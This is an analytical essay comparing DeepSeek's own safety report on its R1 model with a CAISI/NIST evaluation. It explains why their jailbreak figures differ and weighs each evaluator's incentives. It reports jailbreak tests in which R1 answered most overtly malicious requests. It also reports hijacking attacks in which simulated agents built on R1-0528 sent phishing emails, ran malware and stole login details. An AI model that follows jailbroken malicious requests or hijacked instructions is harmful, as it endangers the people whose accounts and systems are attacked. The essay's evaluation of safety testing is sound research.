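Less than two weeks after the Nature paper appeared, CAISI published an evaluation with a much harsher conclusion, which NIST summarizes in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 (a later version of R1) responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. CAISI describes R1-0528 as the most secure of the three DeepSeek models it tested.

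DeepSeek's average of 95.0 and CAISI's 94% do not necessarily contradict each other, because the two evaluations differ in almost every choice that goes into a comparison.

| | DeepSeek's average of 95.0 | CAISI's 94% |
|---|---|---|
| Version | R1 | R1-0528 |
| References | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 |
| Requests | Six public sets, including tests of social bias | Overtly malicious requests |
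| Attack | No added jailbreak reported | A common jailbreak |
| Configuration | HarmBench with risk control | Weights run locally |

The last entry comes from TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than through the vendors' APIs. That can't be true of GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public, but it is credible for DeepSeek's models. CAISI also ran the weights itself in its later evaluations of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4.

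Differences in attack and configuration explain most of the disagreement. When DeepSeek tested R1 with jailbreaks and without risk control, 85.9% of the answers were unsafe, close to CAISI's 94%. The remaining eight-point gap could easily come from different requests, jailbreaks and judges. The difference in model version explains little, since R1-0528 was, if anything, more secure than the R1 DeepSeek tested.

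The choice of reference models explains another part of the difference. In DeepSeek's jailbreak test, GPT-4o gave unsafe answers 30.4% of the time, while the newer US models in CAISI's evaluation responded to only 8% of requests. CAISI didn't test GPT-4o, so its evaluation can't confirm or refute a claim that R1 is as safe as GPT-4o, but it does show that matching GPT-4o would have been a modest achievement by September 2025. CAISI's reference models also include gpt-oss, an open-weight model, so a model with open weights won't necessarily score as R1 did.

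Other tests of R1 support CAISI's finding. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts from HarmBench. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports that this jailbreak test also included GPT-4o. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an academic comparison, R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini. It also gave more than GPT-4 and GPT-4o had in an earlier study, which counted 59 and 79 unsafe responses respectively, using automatic labels that nobody had confirmed by hand.

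CAISI's other main finding was that hijacking attacks were on average 12 times as likely to succeed against agents built on R1-0528 as against those built on US frontier models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. DeepSeek's safety report has no comparable finding. NIST's summary gives the ratio but not the rates, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. The difference would matter to a shop deciding whether to connect an assistant to its refund system.

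### What each evaluator had to gain

DeepSeek was testing its own product. It wrote the in-house questions, built the risk control system and chose the reference models, and it gains if people believe R1 is safe. Peer review provided some check, and Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added details about R1's safety in response to referees' comments. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the paper, said that without this kind of openness it is very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. But referees don't normally rerun a paper's tests, and an AI governance researcher who published a critique of the R1 paper and wrote *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* has called for independent audits.

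CAISI doesn't sell a model, but it has an interest in the result. NIST presents the evaluation as a response to President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and describes CAISI as part of its effort to advance American leadership in AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, announced the results as showing that "American AI dominates" and called the Chinese models "adversary AI". The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) put that phrase near the top. All four reference models were American. Without results for other Chinese models, such as Qwen, the comparison of 94% to 8% can't show whether R1 was unusual among them.

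These interests conflict, which makes the point on which the evaluators agree more convincing. DeepSeek published the 85.9% figure for its own model under jailbreaks even though it had good reason to want a lower one. The results that only one side reports need more caution. These are DeepSeek's low rates with risk control, which depend on a system that it designed and tested itself, and CAISI's ratio of 12 for hijacked agents. An outside tester can check CAISI's ratio by running R1-0528's published weights against US models, and DeepSeek's rates by sending requests to its hosted service, provided that the service still runs R1 with the same system. DeepSeek's GPT-4o results are harder to check because OpenAI's standard API no longer offers the May 2024 snapshot.
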